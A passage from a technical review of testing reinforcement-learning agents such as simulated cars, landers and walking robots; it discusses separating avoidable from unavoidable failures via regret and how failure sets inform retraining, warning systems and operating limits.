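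*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a paper about training agents to pursue the intended goal in unfamiliar situations, works out what is needed instead. It defines an agent's regret in one situation as the gap between its result and the best result that any available policy achieves there. Averaged over all the situations the agent might be in, this regret has two parts:

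average regret = shortfall from the best single policy + irreducible regret.

Irreducible regret is the lowest average regret that any available policy can achieve. It can be above zero when different situations call for different actions and the agent can't tell which situation it is in. At the junction, a car that always turns left has an average regret of 0.4, all of it irreducible, while a car that always turns right has 0.6, of which 0.2 is avoidable. The seed-bug share splits into fault and luck in the same way, with seeds in place of hidden situations.

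Ignoring the second part can also misdirect a search. Some training methods repeatedly give an agent the situations where its regret is highest. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) points out that the agent may already be doing as well as its sensors allow in those situations. Training can then stall, even though the agent could still improve in other situations.

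A fuzzer that looks for the largest gap between an agent and an all-knowing planner could make the same mistake. It would rank the junction higher than a clear road where the agent needlessly crashes 10% of the time, although only the clear road exposes a fault in the car that turns left.

To judge a failure fairly, the tester has to hold fixed what the agent could observe, vary what it couldn't, and compare average results. At the junction, this means running both the tested car and the alternative with the barrier on the left in 40% of runs and on the right in 60%. A second agent with the same sensors is a suitable reference, because knowing where the barrier was in one run doesn't help it in the others. The tester also has to know how likely each hidden situation is, given everything the agent has seen. If the car passed a sign warning that the left exit was closed, the 40% and 60% no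 longer apply.

An agent can often act to find out more, so some failures are avoidable even when information is hidden at first. If the car could have slowed down before the junction and seen the barrier in time to stop, the best policy with the same sensors never crashes. The whole 40% is then avoidable, and the car's mistake was approaching too fast, whichever exit it chose.

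## Whether the distinction matters for repair and monitoring

A developer can use a list of failures to retrain the agent, build a warning system, or decide where the agent may operate. Only retraining gives a reason to discard unavoidable failures, and even then, an avoidable failure may not be worth training on.

### What an agent can learn from a hopeless start

Many training algorithms make an action more likely if it earns more reward than the agent usually gets from the same state. The size of the correction depends on

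A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after action a in state s, and V(s) is the average over the actions the agent might take. If a car starts 10 m from the lorry and every crash costs the same, Q is equal for all actions and A is zero. The agent learns nothing about how to drive. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, make this argument about training against simulated traffic that tries to cause collisions. They add that hopeless situations can make the agent overcautious.

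The argument depends on whether the reward penalizes milder crashes less. If it does, the agent can learn from a crash it can't avoid, because full braking from 10 m still removes 40% of the car's energy before impact.

An agent also has to discover which states are dangerous, but it doesn't need to start in hopeless ones to do so. *Leave no Trace* (2017), a paper about agents that learn to return themselves to their starting point, notes that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state before visiting that state or a similar one. Before the late-braking car hits the lorry, it passes through states where the crash is already unavoidable. A run that starts while the crash is still avoidable therefore includes those states and the decision that led to them.

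That decision is the natural target for repair, and some training methods restart near it. In *RoG-DAgger* (2026), an expert driver takes over when ordinary braking can no longer prevent a crash but a new path still can, and the agent learns from the expert's actions. *ESCAPE* (2026) compares several restart points after a robot's collision. Restarting from the beginning worked best on easy tasks but succeeded in only 67.9% of hard ones. Going back 20 steps made the robot overcautious in hard tasks. In heavy clutter, the best method was to choose randomly among going back 15 steps, going back 20 steps and restarting from the beginning.

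### Feeding bug states back into training

Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, made testing by relaxation part of training:

1. Before training, the fuzzer builds a pool of 500 or 1,000 pairs of states, each with an easier and a harder version of a situation.
2. After every 2% of training, the oracle runs the current policy N times on both states of each pair. It reports the easier state if the policy earned less reward there in all N paired runs.
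3. Reported states go into a collection. A state that the oracle reports in several rounds appears several times, which makes it more likely to be chosen.
4. Each new training run starts from the collection with probability p*, and otherwise from an ordinary initial state.

The 2022 oracle compared failure rates, whereas this one compares rewards and so can also detect wasteful behavior. Requiring a worse result from the easier state in every pair makes false reports due to chance unlikely. If the policy did equally well from both states and never tied, ten pairs would produce a false report only once in 1,024 checks. But the rule also misses bugs. A policy with a 90% chance of doing worse from the easier state in each pair would go unreported about 65% of the time.

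Comparing rewards requires a stronger assumption than comparing failures. A solution that works in the harder state may also work in the easier one but earn less there, for example if the lander has further to descend in the easier state and the score deducts fuel. The oracle could then report a state where the policy is already doing as well as possible.

The share of runs that start from bug states is

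p* = α(1 − Δ),

where Δ is the average change in reward between consecutive runs, after dividing every reward by the largest. If three runs earn 80, 100 and 90, the changes are 0.2 and 0.1, so Δ is 0.15. With α = 0.5, 42.5% of new runs then start from bug states. When rewards fluctuate more, the share falls and the agent practises more from ordinary starts. Eniser and colleagues set α to 0.5 in five domains. In Go To Object they used 0.35, because larger values could reduce the reward from ordinary starts.

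They trained agents five times with this method and five times without it in each domain, then compared the number of bug states in policies that earned similar rewards:

| Domain | Bug states compared with standard training | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Fewer at every reward level | Clearly positive |
| Highway | Substantially fewer across reward levels | Clearly positive |
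| Go To Object, a grid world | Fewer at the two highest levels, mixed below | Mildly positive |
| Dynamic Obstacle, a grid world | Slightly fewer on average at every level | Mildly positive |
| Intersection, a driving task | Fewer at some levels, more at one | Mixed |
| BipedalWalker | Fewer for rewards from 230 to 250, otherwise similar | Mixed |

High-reward policies became slightly rarer, but the best ones still appeared in every domain. Eniser and colleagues suspect that in hard tasks such as BipedalWalker, the agent forgets how to handle ordinary starting states while training on bug states. Where there are few bug states, it may overfit to them.

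The training starts and the bug counts came from the same pool of states, so the improvement may not extend to other states. The method was also compared only with standard training. Starting training runs from every failure, or just from unusual states, might have worked as well.

### Avoidable crashes that made the agent worse

When Kang and colleagues retrained their BipedalWalker agent, they used only crashes that had passed their reference-policy filter. For each testing method, they mixed 10,000 recorded steps from the crashes it found with 90,000 from the agent's original training. They sampled each crash step ten times as often as an ordinary one, so just over half of the steps used in retraining came from crashes. Then they repeated the 12-hour searches and ran the retrained agent from 1,000 random starting states, where the original agent had failed 1.6% of the time.

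| Source of the crashes | Change in crashes found by the same method | Range of changes with the other five methods | Failure rate from random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −51.2% to +15.3% | 2.6% |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −59.3% to +23.5% | 1.3% |
| CureFuzz | 0% | −57.7% to +47.8% | 1.7% |
| G-Model | −14.1% | −2.4% to +27.6% | 1.3% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −79.5% to −2.0% | 1.6% |
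| QDFuzz | −41.5% | −19.5% to +30.7% | 1.9% |

Retraining on QDFuzz's crashes looked best when QDFuzz retested the agent, but MDPFuzz then found 30.7% more crashes than before. Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the number of crashes every method found. In 12 of the 30 pairings where one method supplied the crashes for retraining and another retested the agent, the agent crashed more than before. Five of those were retests by SeqDivFuzz, which had found only 85 crashes in the original agent, so chance may explain them. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 47.8% increase after retraining on CureFuzz's crashes, because that comparison involves thousands of crashes.

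Retraining changed many of the individual failures from random starts, even though the failure rates changed too little to rule out chance. After retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes, the agent failed from 16 of the 1,000 states, the same number as before, but 14 of those were new failures by Kang and colleagues' count of regressions. In University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), Henry Liu, who directs the university's vehicle test facility, calls this the "seesaw problem", in which training fixes one problem and another appears.

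All the crashes were avoidable, so avoidability alone can't explain why some helped and others did harm. Kang and colleagues suspect that CureFuzz's crashes were too unusual, and advise developers to choose representative ones. Another possible reason is that the filter checks only the starting state. A recorded fall may include many steps after the robot could no longer recover, and these received the same tenfold weight as the steps that caused the fall.

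Liu's team trained a car on near misses as well as crashes and measured a 90% improvement in its safety. A near miss shows that a crash was avoidable, because the car avoided it. But near misses are about a thousand times more common than crashes in simulation, so the improvement may come from the extra data.

### Training with and without the distinction

Two studies come close to comparing filtered with unfiltered failures. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, trained an agent to steer a car across a grid to a goal, with controls that sometimes fail at random. At intervals they measured E(s), the agent's success rate from each of a set of stored states, and used it to decide where new training runs should start. One version favored states with a high value of 1 − E(s), the failure probability. The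 other favored states with a high value of

E_best(s) − E(s),

where E_best(s) is the best success rate previously measured near s. This difference estimates how much of the failure probability is avoidable.

On a map with a region from which even the best agent would often fail, the version that used the difference reached the goal significantly more often than the other version. In records from a closely related pair of methods, weighting by failure alone kept training in the difficult region after the agent could no longer improve there, which may explain the result.

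This supports the distinction, but Gros and colleagues designed the map to show the effect. The estimate also relies on the agent's own past results, so if the agent has always done badly in some region, E_best is low there and avoidable failures look unavoidable.

Mei and colleagues used a program that changes one vehicle's path in recorded traffic to provoke a collision. They counted a changed path as solvable if an expert driver that knew the other vehicles' future movements avoided a collision and completed at least 85% of the route. They then retrained the program to favor solvable paths, which cut the share of unsolvable paths from 3.95% to 0.13%.

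| Training traffic | Crash rate in normal traffic | Crash rate in provoked conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 40.31% |
| Provoked conflicts, unrestricted | 15.95% | 35.77% |
| Provoked conflicts, nearly all solvable | 14.79% | 33.27% |
| The same, favoring those the agent would probably fail | 11.80% | 31.37% |

The differences between the second and third rows are small compared with the variation between training runs. But with the unsolvable conflicts removed, the agent reached a crash rate below 16% in normal traffic in 27% fewer training steps. If those conflicts had only wasted time, removing 4% of them should have saved only about 4% of the steps. They may have harmed training, or the agent may have met them more than 3.95% of the time, since that figure covers all the candidate paths and training used the ones most likely to cause a collision. Retraining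 the program may also have changed the solvable conflicts. In normal traffic, choosing among solvable conflicts reduced crashes more than removing the unsolvable ones did.

Neither study trains on one fixed list of failures with and without the unavoidable ones. A direct test could use Lunar Lander, where at least half of the crashes from the fuzzer's states were unavoidable:

1. The tester collects failures of one trained agent and uses a search to sort them into avoidable, unavoidable and undecided.
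2. The tester retrains copies of the agent with the same number of ordinary runs. One group gets nothing else, and the others get equal numbers of extra runs from all the failures, only the avoidable ones or only the unavoidable ones.
3. The tester repeats each retraining with several random seeds.
4. The tester measures every copy on ordinary starts and on new, solvable states from a different fuzzer.

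If unavoidable failures neither help nor harm training, the group trained on all failures should need about twice as many extra runs to match the group trained only on avoidable ones. If unavoidable failures do harm training, the group trained only on them should perform worse than the group given no extra runs.

### Warning systems

A warning can be useful even when a crash is unavoidable, because it gives time to reduce the damage. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the last 25 steps before the robot fell from 25 steps of a successful run. They trained one classifier on the falls found by each of six testing methods, then tested each classifier on the falls from all six. In 27 of the 36 combinations the classifier was more than 95% accurate, and no classifier raised false alarms on more than 5.2% of the successful runs.

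Only 30% of the sequences came from falls, so a classifier that never gave a warning would have been 70% accurate. The least accurate classifier was right 93.2% of the time and gave almost no false alarms, so it missed about 22% of the falls. The 25 steps may also begin after the robot is already certain to fall, in which case the classifier detects a fall in progress, too late to help prevent it.

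*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) examines nine simulated collisions, four unavoidable and five the driving system's fault. On average, the estimated time to collision crossed its danger limit 2.24 seconds before impact, while the braking needed to avoid the crash crossed its limit only 0.23 seconds before. An alarm based only on required braking would therefore leave almost no time to act.

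Some safety systems take control from the agent instead of just giving a warning. *Recovery RL* (2020) estimates the risk of each action the agent proposes and switches to a separate recovery policy when the risk is too high. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) learns the boundary around states from which failure is unavoidable, to leave the agent as much freedom as possible. Learning such a boundary takes examples from both sides. If a tester deletes the unavoidable failures, the only examples left from beyond the boundary are states the agent reached through its own mistakes. For this purpose, the tester should keep unavoidable failures and label them.

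### Limits on where an agent may operate

Unavoidable failures can also show where an agent should drive more slowly or not at all. In *Qualia as control-theoretic constructs for autonomous agents*, a simulated car meets two pedestrians who step into its path. The best controller still collided in 13.1% of runs, and 89% of these collisions happened when both pedestrians appeared at once while the car was travelling faster than 72 km/h. The car reacted after 0.05 seconds and could brake at no more than 8 m/s², so no controller could have prevented these collisions once the pedestrians had appeared.

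Better emergency braking decisions can't shorten the car's stopping distance, but halving the car's speed to 36 km/h would cut that distance from about 26 m to less than 7 m. An oracle that reports only avoidable failures would omit these collisions, although they are the evidence for a lower speed limit. If the test began before the pedestrians appeared, the same collisions could count as avoidable, because the car could have slowed down in time. Whether they are then the agent's fault depends partly on whether the agent or its operator chooses the speed.
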